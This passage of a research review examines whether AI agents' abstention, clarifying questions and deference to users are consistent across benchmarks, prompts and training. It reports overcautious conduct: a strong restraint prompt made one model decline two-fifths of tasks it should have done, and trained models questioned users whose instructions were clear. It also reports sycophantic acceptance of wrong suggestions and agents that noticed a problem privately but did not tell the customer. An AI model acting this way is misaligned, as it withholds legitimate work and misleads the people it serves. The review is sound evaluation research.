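The four models ranked in the same order on abstention after the move, but only Opus's lead is secure. The other three scored within three points of one another. Kimi's six-point rise in abstention may also be due to chance, because its score ranged from 52.1% to 57.5% over three runs in the same harness. Its 17-point gain on tasks that called for action is much larger than that variation.

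Opus's 13-point rise in abstention is also too large to dismiss as noise. But the researchers accessed the model through a different provider in the second test, so the harness may not be the only cause.

In the OpenClaw harness, the abstention scores were 92.2% for Opus, 62.1% for GLM-5, 58.5% for GPT-5.5 and 52.1% for Kimi. In OpenAI's kit, they were 61.2% for GPT-5.5, 60.8% for GLM-5 and 58.1% for Kimi. GLM-5 scored higher than GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw and lower in OpenAI's kit, but both gaps are too small to mean much.

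### One sentence of permission

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could make agents more restrained. In the mild version, they added one sentence permitting the agent to ask or decline if it couldn't complete the request correctly or an important detail was unclear. In the strong version, they ordered the agent to check the request for specific problems and not to proceed if it found any. The table gives results with no addition, then with the mild and strong versions.

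| Model | Abstained correctly | Abstained needlessly | Both versions of a task right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.0 / 65.5 / 75.1% | 5.4 / 9.9 / 11.5% | 40.1 / 55.6 / 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.0 / 58.4 / 67.0% | 7.6 / 14.5 / 9.5% | 36.9 / 47.8 / 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0 / 87.7 / 92.9% | 18.8 / 29.1 / 40.7% | 59.1 / 55.5 / 51.2% |

The single mild sentence raised Gemini 3 Flash's abstention score by more than 21 points, to the level the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached without it. A buyer who compared the two models under different prompts could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for a difference in the models' own tendency to abstain.

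Opus remained the most restrained of the three models under every prompt, but the strong prompt moved it from first to last at getting both versions of a task right. It was already cautious, and with this prompt it held back on two-fifths of the tasks it should have completed. The same prompt improved the other two models' overall results. So a prompt can change how models rank on judgment without changing how they rank on restraint.

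### Changes in level and changes in order

A study of one model can detect a change in how often that model asks. To detect a change in how models rank by how often they ask, researchers have to apply the same change to several models, preferably more than three or four.

| Study | What changed | Models | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Note about the user | 1 | Level only |
| Scale AI | Prompting strategy | 1 | Level only |
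| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Stated costs, reasoning | 2 | Level, indirectly |
| Trinh and colleagues | Question tools, guidance | 4, one per kit | Level; order only of model and kit together |
| Liu and colleagues | Harness | 4 | Level; large changes in order |
| Liu and colleagues | Restraint prompt | 3 | Level; large changes in order |
| Zhang and colleagues | Limit on questions | 8 | Both |
| Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues | Encouragement to ask | 6 | Both |

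The two studies that can detect both kinds of change disagree about whether the models keep their ranking. In *Ambig-SWE*, encouraging models to ask reordered them (the rank correlation was only 0.26). In the customer-service study, models' costs with no limit on questions correlate at 0.98 with their costs under a limit of three (calculated here from the published averages). The cost of the most expensive model fell from 7.8 units to 3.6 and that of the least expensive from 1.8 to 1.5, yet only two neighbouring models swapped places. But a limit mainly affects the models that ask most and does little to move the others above them, whereas encouragement can push models in opposite directions. DeepSeek-V2, for example, asked less the more the instructions urged it to ask.

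A larger study suggests that the ranking of models can be very stable across prompts for a related behaviour, refusal. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 chat models 72 system prompts and measured how readily they refused safe and harmful requests. The published statistics imply that differences between models account for about 91% of the variation in readiness to refuse, while the prompt's aim and level of detail together account for less than 4%. The 91% figure is probably somewhat too high, because three of the models answered at most 30 requests each and the others answered 850.

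Prompts that called for clarification raised the share of clarifying replies from 32.3% to 47.4%, a larger change than in refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth don't report this share for each model, so we can't tell from their results whether the models that clarified most under one prompt also did so under another.

Even if models rank the same under different prompts by how often they ask, the ranking may change between domains. With no limit on questions, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick asked more optional questions than Llama 3.3 70B in airline conversations (3.44 versus 0.08 per conversation) but fewer in shopping tasks (0.22 versus 1.86 per task). The researchers chose this pair as a striking example, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

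## What studies of other model traits show about consistency

Psychologists have argued for almost a century about how consistently people behave from one situation to another. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings, and found that a child's honesty in one setting only weakly predicted honesty in another. Walter Mischel reviewed the wider research in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and argued that correlations between a person's behavior in different situations rarely exceed 0.3 to 0.4. AGENTABSTAIN's estimate of 0.33 for agents facing different reasons to stop is in the same range.

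The main reply to Mischel concerns averages. Seymour Epstein found that people look much more consistent when researchers average their behaviour over many occasions, just as AGENTABSTAIN ranks models more reliably by eight triggers together than by one. If any two situations correlate at r, the average over k situations correlates with the average over another k at

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.3 and ten situations, this is 3 ÷ 3.7, or 0.81, so both sides of the debate can be right about the same data.

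Averages are less help to a company that wants to know how a model will handle refunds, because it has to predict one new situation. With r = 0.3, an average over ten situations correlates with a single new one at only 0.49, and averaging over more can never raise that above √0.3, or 0.55. (A correlation of this size is still useful. When David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted famous experiments on the power of situations to the same scale, the effects were no larger.)

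### Narrow traits and if-then patterns

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes the philosopher John Doris's distinction between behaving the same way each time a situation recurs and behaving the same way across different situations. For example, someone may always eat moderately in restaurants but not at home or when drinking. Doris accepts that most people have such "local" traits but doubts that most have broad ones like temperance or compassion. By analogy, a model might reliably ask about missing values in code without a general tendency to ask.

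Mischel later objected that readers had taken his book to mean that people show no consistency. He and his colleagues then looked for stable if-then patterns. At a summer camp, they recorded how children reacted when another child teased or approached them and when an adult warned them. One child responded to teasing with verbal aggression, while another seldom did. Each child's behaviour changed with the situation, but the way it changed could be characteristic of that child. A model's help-seeking would generalize in this sense if the same kinds of situation led it to ask for help in different domains.

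Mischel also warned against sorting situations by their outward labels. A person who feels criticized at a bowling alley and at the office may react the same way in both. "Coding" and "customer support" are also outward labels. A model's behaviour may depend more on whether a fact is missing or contradictory, or on whether anyone is available to answer, so it could behave similarly in two domains that are alike in those respects.

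Some situations leave little room for personality. Daring and cautious drivers both stop at red lights, so you can hardly tell them apart there. Similarly, when a support policy spells out when to transfer a customer, a model's transfers reveal little about its own tendency to defer.

### What models report about themselves

The easiest way to predict a model's behaviour is to ask the model about it. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models standard questionnaires about broad traits, such as agreeableness, and about self-regulation. They then gave them tasks adapted from psychology experiments, under 27 combinations of prompt, sampling temperature and random seed. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then was given the same dilemma again with a user's opposite opinion added.

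Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one that clearly beat chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

In the same study, models told to adopt an agreeable personality described themselves as far more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed only slightly, and inconsistently across different wordings of the instruction. A developer who checked the instruction only with a questionnaire would have thought it worked.

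There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The study tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and none that reason step by step before answering. Broad traits also predict specific acts poorly in people, with correlations seldom above 0.2, so the questionnaire may have been the wrong tool.

Several of the same researchers tested that second possibility in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). Before a task, they asked 11 models about the specific behaviour it involved. For example, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and checked whether its answers and its behaviour rose and fell together. Then they repeated the test with the questions and the task in separate conversations.

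| Behaviour | Link within one conversation | Link across conversations | How well the behaviour itself repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the average link was 0.40 for the first three behaviours, about as strong as the link between people's intentions and their actions. Including implicit bias lowered the average to 0.25. Under the same conditions, answers to questions about broad traits predicted almost nothing.

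Across conversations, the link between what models said about themselves and how they behaved remained for honesty but not for sycophancy. For implicit bias, the link remained but was reversed. The more firmly a model stated its intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its word associations were.

The last column may explain why sycophancy was different. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in both kinds of conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had been influencing the behaviour. A model that has just endorsed independent judgment may act more independently because the endorsement is still in the conversation. In Qwen 235B, removing the questions almost exactly reversed the order of the settings from most to least sycophantic (a correlation of −0.96).

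These correlations compare one model with itself under different settings, so they don't show that sycophancy is random or that researchers can't rank models by it. If a model sided with the user in 60% of dilemmas under every setting, with only random variation, the correlation would be close to zero even though the model's overall tendency was stable.

### Comparing models by their own descriptions

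Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested 25 models to see whether those that describe themselves as more careful are more careful. They turned questionnaire items on empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotion regulation into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action. In one request, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking, while all the human raters preferred to wait.

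The researchers compared the models' self-descriptions with their advice, using only scenarios on which people disagreed so that a model wouldn't depart from its description just to avoid an obviously bad choice. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Their self-descriptions also often failed to predict how the models ranked against one another.

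The finding about rankings is stronger than the other, which treats the midpoint of a rating scale as equivalent to half of a set of invented scenarios. The two are not equivalent, and slightly different scenarios could push most models below 50%. That would not explain why a model that describes itself as less impulsive than another often gives advice that is no less impulsive.

The models also only gave advice, so the study doesn't show how impulsively they would act with tools. The researchers told them to recommend exactly one of the two actions, because most models otherwise hedged. This meant that a model that would normally have asked the user about their savings couldn't.

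Asking a model whether it tends to seek help is therefore a poor substitute for watching it work. If a company asks in one conversation and deploys the model in another, the answer may not predict much about how the model will behave. If it asks at the start of the job itself, the answer may be more accurate, but partly because the question has changed the model's behaviour. The question could then be useful for shaping behaviour, as long as the company keeps it in the prompt after deployment.

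The result for honesty is a partial exception. It concerns how a model reports and revises its confidence, which is one of two factors in a decision to escalate. A specific question might reveal something about this factor, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that it is largely unrelated to the second factor, the model's threshold for acting.

### How well agents resist bad advice

*XYEval* measures deference by observing it in several kinds of work. Its name comes from the "XY problem", in which someone asks for help with an attempted solution, X, instead of their real problem, Y. For example, a driver whose engine is making a terrifying noise might ask how to install a louder stereo to drown it out.

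The researchers took six existing benchmarks and added a confident but wrong suggestion from the user to each task. For example, a programmer might blame the wrong file for a bug, or an airline customer might misremember that upgrading to business class will solve everything. The correct solution stayed the same, and the suggestion was an opinion rather than an order, so an agent could ignore it and still succeed. The table shows how much of its original score each model lost.

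| Kind of work | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 11.2% | 22.7% | 26.5% | 37.2% | 25.9% |
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | 16.1% | 20.5% | 10.5% | 9.2% | 10.9% |
| Coding (SWE-bench Pro) | 16.2% | 16.5% | gained 2.4% | 20.3% | 30.8% |
| Terminal work | 9.1% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 34.4% | 46.7% |
| Hard expert questions | 8.7% | 15.9% | 6.3% | 11.6% | 11.2% |
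| Tool use | 6.0% | 20.6% | 17.8% | 18.0% | 26.2% |

Every model was vulnerable, but their ranking varied considerably across benchmarks. Opus lost the least in customer support, terminal work and tool use, but the second most on SWE-bench Verified. Rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, calculated for this report from the published losses, average 0.29 and range from −0.9 to 0.9. The correlation between the two coding benchmarks is −0.1, so the ranking was not consistent even within that domain.

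With five models, these correlations are very imprecise. The three Gemini models were within two points on SWE-bench Verified, so their order could easily be due to chance. Averaging over the six benchmarks helps here too, giving a reliability of about 0.70 if the published losses are representative. Opus's average loss was 11% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 25%, a difference that would probably persist on similar tasks.

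However, the models did not all receive the same misleading suggestions. On the expert questions, every model wrote its own. In terminal work, each Gemini model wrote its own, but Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote those for Claude and GPT. A model may be especially likely to accept its own mistakes, which could account for some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 46.7% loss.

The size of a loss is also a poor measure of how often an agent followed bad advice, because following it does more harm in some kinds of work than in others. When the researchers ordered agents to comply with the bad suggestions on SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50.2% of the tasks, compared with 77.2% originally. The agents could run tests, discover that a suggestion had failed, and correct the code, whereas a customer support agent that cancels an order on bad advice cannot undo the cancellation.

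### Giving way or failing to check

Much of what *XYEval* measures is unquestioning acceptance of a suggestion rather than giving way in the strict sense. A language model classified the cases in which agents followed the suggestion. In 54% to 89% of them, depending on the model tested, the agent accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it. The agent expressed doubt but complied anyway in 2% to 19%, and appealed to the user's authority in 2% to 10%.

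Customer support was different. In their private reasoning, agents noted the problem with the suggestion in an average of 92% of conversations. But the three Gemini models failed to mention it to the customer in 23% to 34% of those conversations. An agent in this position already has the information it needs but lacks the readiness to raise the problem.

In the main test, the simulated customers accepted the agent's guidance as soon as it objected. Making them insist until the agent explained its objection had surprisingly little effect on the Gemini models, whose losses grew by less than five percentage points in every domain, except in one case where they shrank slightly. Telling the agent to expect insistence and defend its reasoning had a much larger effect, reducing losses on airline tasks with insistent customers from just over half to between 16% and 29%.

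A general warning about misleading suggestions also worked much better for some kinds of tasks than for others. It reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss from 46.7% to 18.3% on terminal tasks but left its loss on SWE-bench Verified at about 11%. So an instruction that makes an agent more independent in one domain may not do so in another.

These results fit those of Yang and colleagues, who found that the kind of task mattered much more than the model family. Together, the results suggest that models differ in how readily they give in, but that a model's behavior on one kind of task is a weak predictor of its behavior on another.

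### When giving way means calling a person

*XYEval* also reports customer support losses for each type of company. For each type, the researchers had two wrong suggestions and used the second if the first was part of the correct solution.

| Company | Wrong suggestions | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Upgrade to business class; cancel the booking | 25.6% | 42.2% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 47.6% |
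| Shop | Cancel the order; change the address | 10.9% | 12.7% | 24.0% | 33.7% | 30.9% |
| Phone company | Transfer to a person; switch off roaming | gained 1.8% | 13.0% | 3.6% | 28.6% | 2.7% |

The models' order was more stable across the three types of company (average rank correlation 0.6) than across the six benchmarks, and Opus lost the least each time. This may be because all three types used the same harness and the same kind of simulated customer.

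The phone company's tasks come closest to a test of help-seeking. When the agent could finish a task alone, the customer suggested a transfer to a person, so an agent that gave in would transfer a case it should have kept. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost more than a quarter of its score, GPT-5.5 lost 13% and the others lost almost nothing. Under the company's policy, agents must try every possible fix before transferring a customer, which may have helped most of them resist. But the published scores don't show how many failures were transfers, so they can't be used to rank the models by readiness to escalate.

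An agent can also hand over a case to end an argument, as GPT-5.2 did with the gift card customer. In one airline conversation, a customer demanded compensation for a flight that had already taken place, and the agent correctly refused. When the customer asked whether it was calling them a liar and demanded a supervisor, the agent reasoned that further argument was unhelpful and transferred the customer. A count of escalations would include this as help-seeking, even though the agent had no question that a supervisor needed to answer.

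A model that gives way to users may therefore ask for help more or less often, depending on what the user wants. A compliant agent will more often transfer a customer who demands a supervisor. It will probably ask fewer questions when a programmer confidently names the wrong cause of a bug, because it accepts the diagnosis and starts work. Across models, the correlation between giving way and asking for help could then be positive in customer support and negative in coding.

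Giving way to the user and asking for missing information could plausibly be opposed in every domain, because both may depend on how reluctant an agent is to raise problems. An agent that notices a flaw in the user's plan and keeps quiet may also keep quiet when it notices that a fact is missing. If so, training an agent to speak up would make it ask more and give way less. The *XYEval* results are compatible with this explanation but don't test it, because they don't include how often the agents asked for missing information.

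### How much this says about help-seeking

Comparing the same models across benchmarks doesn't settle whether they behave consistently. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear in all three of *XYEval*, HIL-BENCH and AGENTABSTAIN. GPT-5.5 lost less to bad advice on average than Gemini (20% against 25%) and resolved slightly more of HIL-BENCH's blockers, but it showed less restraint in AGENTABSTAIN. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted bad advice best, and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, was the most restrained model in AGENTABSTAIN. This hints at consistency, but the two results come from different versions of the model, and the restraint score counts refusals as well as questions.

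None of these studies of personality, bias or giving way measured help-seeking directly. They mainly support observing what models do, in fresh conversations and across many situations, before describing a general tendency. They also make modest consistency a reasonable starting assumption, since correlations of around 0.3 appear for people, for AGENTABSTAIN's reasons to stop and for *XYEval*'s six benchmarks. Those figures agree partly by coincidence, because each depends on which people, models and situations the researchers included.

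Direct measurements of asking should carry more weight than that assumption, and they are somewhat more encouraging. Recall in HIL-BENCH and ask rates in LHAW both correlated more strongly between domains than assumed, so asking may be a more consistent trait than giving way. But both benchmarks encouraged every model to ask, with similar wording throughout, which would tend to make the models' ranking more stable than in ordinary deployments.

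A researcher could measure deference and help-seeking together by combining two existing designs. Each task would have four versions, with and without a missing fact and with and without a misleading suggestion from the user. The agent would have the same way to ask questions in all four. If the suggestion made agents ask less about the missing fact, deference to the user would be suppressing help-seeking. Running all four versions in coding, research and customer support would show whether this effect, and how the models ranked on each behaviour, held across domains.

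## Whether training a model to ask in one domain carries over to others

The comparisons so far used models as their developers released them, so they can't show whether training a model to ask transfers across domains. To test this, researchers train a model to ask in one domain and measure how often and how well it asks in another.

### Between databases and software

Elfeki and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, on HIL-BENCH's two domains. They trained one copy on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and kept 30 tasks in each domain for testing. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

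During training, the agent earned 0.3 points for each question that matched one of the task's blockers and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or had already been answered. At the end, it also received a bonus equal to the fraction of the blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, an agent that finds all four and asks two useless questions scores 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 1 = 2.0. An agent that asks one useful question and then guesses scores 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and one that never asks scores zero. The agent earned nothing extra for solving the task.

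Another version of the paper, *HiL Bench*, has a figure showing the scores before and after training. The middle column follows the apparent order of the figure's labels.

| Ask-F1 on | Before training | After training on the other domain | After training on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Software tasks | 4% | 12% | 21% |

Training in the same domain also raised the share of tasks solved within three attempts, from 11% to 24% on databases and from 1% to 7% on software. In a blog post announcing *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) call the improvement on software after database training their most important finding.

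The gains in the untrained domain are evidence of transfer, but the test was small. The 30 software tasks contain roughly 107 blockers. If precision and recall were equal, an Ask-F1 of 4% would mean the agent resolved about 4 of them, and 12% would mean about 13. The scores come from a single base model.

### What the two domains have in common

Less than half of the improvement that Elfeki and colleagues measured carried over from one domain to the other. Training on software produced 12 of the 28 points gained on databases, and training on databases produced 8 of the 17 points gained on software. The rest depended on training in the same domain, perhaps because the agent learned where gaps tend to appear in a database or a code project. These results suggest that Elfeki and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model learned no patterns specific to databases or software, but learned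 to "detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it".

The part that did carry over may also be narrower than a general skill. The agent used the same question tool in both domains, and the same simulated user answered its questions. That user rejects broad questions and resolves at most one blocker at a time. An agent that learned from database tasks to ask short, specific questions about one detail would get better answers on software tasks too, even if it had become no better at noticing missing information. It might also have learned only that using the tool helps. The agent scored just 4% before training, so using the tool more often could have raised its score considerably.

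The reward encouraged questions even when they were unlikely to help. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and a useless question costs 0.1. Asking pays on average if the chance p of finding a blocker satisfies

p × 0.55 > (1 − p) × 0.1,

which means any chance above about 15%. The model may therefore have become generally readier to ask, and this readiness would follow it into any domain with the same tool. Precision rose along with recall after training in the same domain, so the model did more than ask indiscriminately. But every HIL-BENCH task contains blockers, so the experiment couldn't reveal whether the trained model would pester someone who had given it complete instructions.

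A harder test would change the domain, the tool, the way the user replies and the kind of information that is missing. It would also include tasks with nothing missing. To separate learning to ask from learning to work in the harness, it would need a second copy of the model, trained on the same tasks but not rewarded for asking questions.

### A rule that carried over because its input did

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on written examples of how to decide whether to escalate, using hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments. Each example took the accuracy from the signal and compared the expected cost of acting with the cost of escalating. The training appeared to transfer perfectly to the film task, which they had kept for testing.

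After training, the model made the best decision in every film case, across six ratios of error cost to escalation cost (from 2 to 50) and three ways of describing the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fairly conclude that it learned a general procedure. However, the film cases stated the accuracy in the same sort of sentence as the training cases, so the model had to find a number and do a short calculation, which required no knowledge of films or of its own abilities.

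When the researchers removed the signal, the model's decisions were right 84.7% of the time on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans, although it had trained on both. It had started making up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. With any figure in that range, the model should act at cost ratios of 2 and 4 and escalate at 8 and above, so it treated nearly every booking alike at a given ratio. This works well when the ratio is so low or so high that the details of the case hardly matter. At a ratio of 4, where they matter most, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

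In terms of the cost model, the training taught the decision rule but did not improve the model's knowledge of its own accuracy. A company that can measure how accurate its agent is on each type of case could put that figure in the prompt and expect a model trained this way to apply the same rule to refunds as to bookings. For most work, nobody has such a figure. The researchers removed the signal only from datasets used in training, so the experiment did not test the situation an agent usually faces, in which both the domain and the agent's chance of being right are unfamiliar.

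### From vague requests to ambiguous questions

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, trained models on a wider range of subjects and tested them on more distant tasks. They built their benchmark, VagueBench, from about 4,900 complete, real requests to a commercial AI assistant, and made two vaguer versions of each. For example, one request is for a five-bullet summary of an article, focused on the economic implications. The first vague version keeps the details but replaces "summarize" with "work on". The second is only "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knows the full request and reveals a detail when the model asks about it. The benchmark tests only conversation, so the models had no tools.

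Seven models that had not been trained to ask questions, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each asked one in response to at most 11% of the vague requests. The researchers then tried four ways to make Qwen3.5-27B ask more. Two required no training. The first was a prompt encouraging questions, and the second was Uncertainty of Thoughts, which uses extra computation at inference time to choose questions. The other two were fine-tuning on high-scoring conversations and training with their own method, DialogGRPO.

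DialogGRPO first maps out a tree of possible conversations. At each point, a stronger model that knows the hidden details proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. The method scores each question on the details it obtains immediately and on how complete the final answers are further along that branch. It then trains the model being taught to prefer the higher-scoring questions among those proposed at the same point. If three questions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the method's scaling constant is 1, the first counts about 3.4 times as much in training as the second, and the third about 0.3 times as much as the second.

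The table shows how often each version of Qwen3.5-27B asked.

| Version | Vague goal | Vague goal, details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Encouraged by a prompt | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned on good conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Zhang and colleagues take the effect of the prompt as proof that the untrained model can already elicit missing information and that something suppresses this ability. But the prompted model asked about complete requests almost as often as it asked about vague ones. The prompt made the model more likely to ask, but not noticeably better at judging when to ask. Only the two trained versions reliably distinguished vague requests from complete ones.

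The researchers then tested the trained models on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, many of which have more than one valid reading. The two base models they used had reached similar ask rates on VagueBench.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it asked about, before | After | Share of its questions that were about ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.1% | 16.3% | about 68% |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.1% | 34.4% | about 64% |

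(The last column is a new calculation from the published scores after training.)

Both models asked much more often than before, but far less often than on VagueBench. The low rates partly reflect the type of question rather than a failure of transfer. A model can answer a question about who played Annie by naming several actresses, but it can't cover every possible meaning of "Help me work on this article". Still, after the same training, one model asked twice as often as the other on AmbigQA, a difference that a developer would have had no reason to expect from VagueBench alone, where the two behaved alike.

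About a third of the trained models' questions on AmbigQA were about items that annotators had judged clear. If half the dataset is ambiguous, Qwen asked questions on roughly 8% of the clear items and Gemma on roughly 20%. So Gemma, whose readiness to ask carried over more, probably also asked more needless questions.

The second distant test, MultiWOZ 2.4, is closer to customer support. In its conversations, a system has to find out what a customer wants and complete a task such as a booking. After training, Qwen's success rate rose from 11.4% to 24.7% and Gemma's from 15.1% to 17.8%. These gains are encouraging, but they don't establish that the trained models asked more or better questions in these conversations, because the figures measure completed tasks and a model can fail a task for many reasons besides not asking. GPT-5.4 had the highest success rate, 39.9%, although it seldom asked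 on VagueBench.

### Needless questions after training

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on questions about mathematics and medicine. One learned from questions with missing details, and the other from questions containing confident false claims that it had to correct. Training deducted 2 points for answering early and 0.8 for asking an irrelevant question, and awarded 1 point for asking a question that covered every missing detail.

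The researchers tested both copies on AskBench, their own benchmark, which covers the same two fields plus graduate-level science and a mixed set of reasoning problems. They also used IN3, a set of clear and vague instructions written for agents. The first two columns give the share of final answers that came after the model had dealt with every missing detail or false claim.

| Model | All missing details obtained | All false claims corrected | Asked about vague instructions | Asked about clear instructions |
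|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21% | 19% | 65% | 0% |
| Trained on missing details | 68% | 64% | 94% | 38% |
| Trained on false claims | 81% | 89% | 100% | 50% |

The improvement on missing details extended to the two subjects left out of training, but both trained models also began to question people whose instructions were clear. The IN3 percentages fit a test with only 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, so one model asked needlessly about three of the clear tasks and the other about four. Numbers this small are weak evidence, but the direction is what one would expect from the reward, because every training conversation began with something missing or false and answering at once was penalized most heavily. HIL-BENCH's training was similar, so the lack of complete tasks in its test is a serious gap.

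Training the model to correct false claims also made it better at asking for missing details, and vice versa. This fits the idea that giving way to users and failing to ask both come from a reluctance to raise problems. However, in both kinds of training the first reply should rarely be an answer, so the two copies of the model may have learned only to hold off answering at the start of a conversation.

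The benchmark's accuracy scores seem less reliable than its counts of the questions models asked. On graduate-level science questions with no missing information, the accuracy of the copy trained on false claims rose from 31% to 78%, above GPT-4.1's 70%. A grading fault or an overlap with the training data seems a more likely explanation for such a large gain than training a 7-billion-parameter model to correct users.

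One way to reduce needless questions is to penalize them during training. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) describe CIGAsk, which adds 0.3 to the reward if the model asks about an ambiguous query, and subtracts 0.3 if it asks about a clear query or fails to ask about an ambiguous one. A second part of the reward measures how useful the user's reply was. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and this part of the reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the ratio. For example, a financial table may list a figure for both 2018 and 2019. If learning which year the user means raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, this part of the reward is 0.3 × ln 4, or about 0.42.

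On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, the trained Qwen2.5-7B asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous queries but also, even with the penalty, on 26.0% of the clear ones. Because only 16% of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous, about three-fifths of the queries it asked about were clear. Gemma-2-9B, trained the same way with identical rewards and data, asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous queries and 3.1% of the clear ones. The number of needless questions therefore depended heavily on the base model.

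The paper reports that CIGAsk "transfers across datasets", but for two of those datasets the researchers retrained the model on the new data. Those results show that the method is useful to a developer who has training data for each domain, but they don't show that a model trained on finance asks well elsewhere. The researchers tested that more directly with two sets of general-knowledge questions that the model had never trained on. It asked about 5.6% of the items in one set and 9.4% in the other.

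Li and colleagues present these low rates as appropriate restraint, but the rates could equally mean that the habit of asking mostly failed to carry over from finance. The 9.4% comes from NQ Open, whose questions come from the same source as those in AmbigNQ, another of the paper's datasets, where 79% of questions are ambiguous. If even a third of the NQ Open questions were ambiguous too, the model must have failed to ask about most of them. Telling restraint from failure to notice ambiguity would require a label for each question, and the test had none.

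### Why transfer doesn't reveal an existing disposition

Even if later experiments confirm broad transfer, with new tools, new kinds of gaps and no increase in needless questions, they would not show that untrained models have a general tendency to ask for help. Training can create a general habit where there was none. A surgeon who learns to use checklists at work may start using them at home, but this would not show how careful she was in either place before.

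Training can also transfer between domains however the models rank in each. In an invented example, four models receive the same training in coding, which raises each model's ask rate by 20 points in coding and 10 points in customer support. Because the gains are equal across models, the ranking in each domain stays the same.

| Model | Coding, before | Support, before | Coding, after | Support, after |
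|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 40% | 20% | 60% | 30% |

Training each of the four models to ask for help more often in coding raised its ask rate in support by half as much. A developer could therefore use coding tasks to make any of them ask more in support. However, the rank correlation between the models' ask rates in coding and in support was zero both before and after training, so their coding ask rates wouldn't help someone choose among them for a support desk.

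A released model may ask consistently across domains only because its developer trained it separately for each kind of work, so consistency alone doesn't show transfer. OpenAI, for instance, could teach the Model Spec's single norm on clarifying questions with separate examples for coding, research and support. Outsiders can't tell this apart from transfer without knowing what was in the training data, which is why the clearest transfer experiments use open-weight models that researchers train themselves. The norm's phrase "as appropriate" also leaves the threshold for asking to the training examples, which could set it differently in each domain.

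A more direct test would be to alter a model's internal activity without first training it to ask. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues changed how often Gemma 3 27B abstained by altering its activity along a direction linked to confidence. A researcher could find such a direction using only coding tasks, then alter the activity along it while the model handles support cases. If the model asked more often when its confidence was lowered, that would be evidence that decisions in both domains draw on the same internal signal, which the experiment could not have created because it involved no training. The model might still require more confidence to issue a refund than to edit a file, so the researcher would also have to measure the threshold in each domain.
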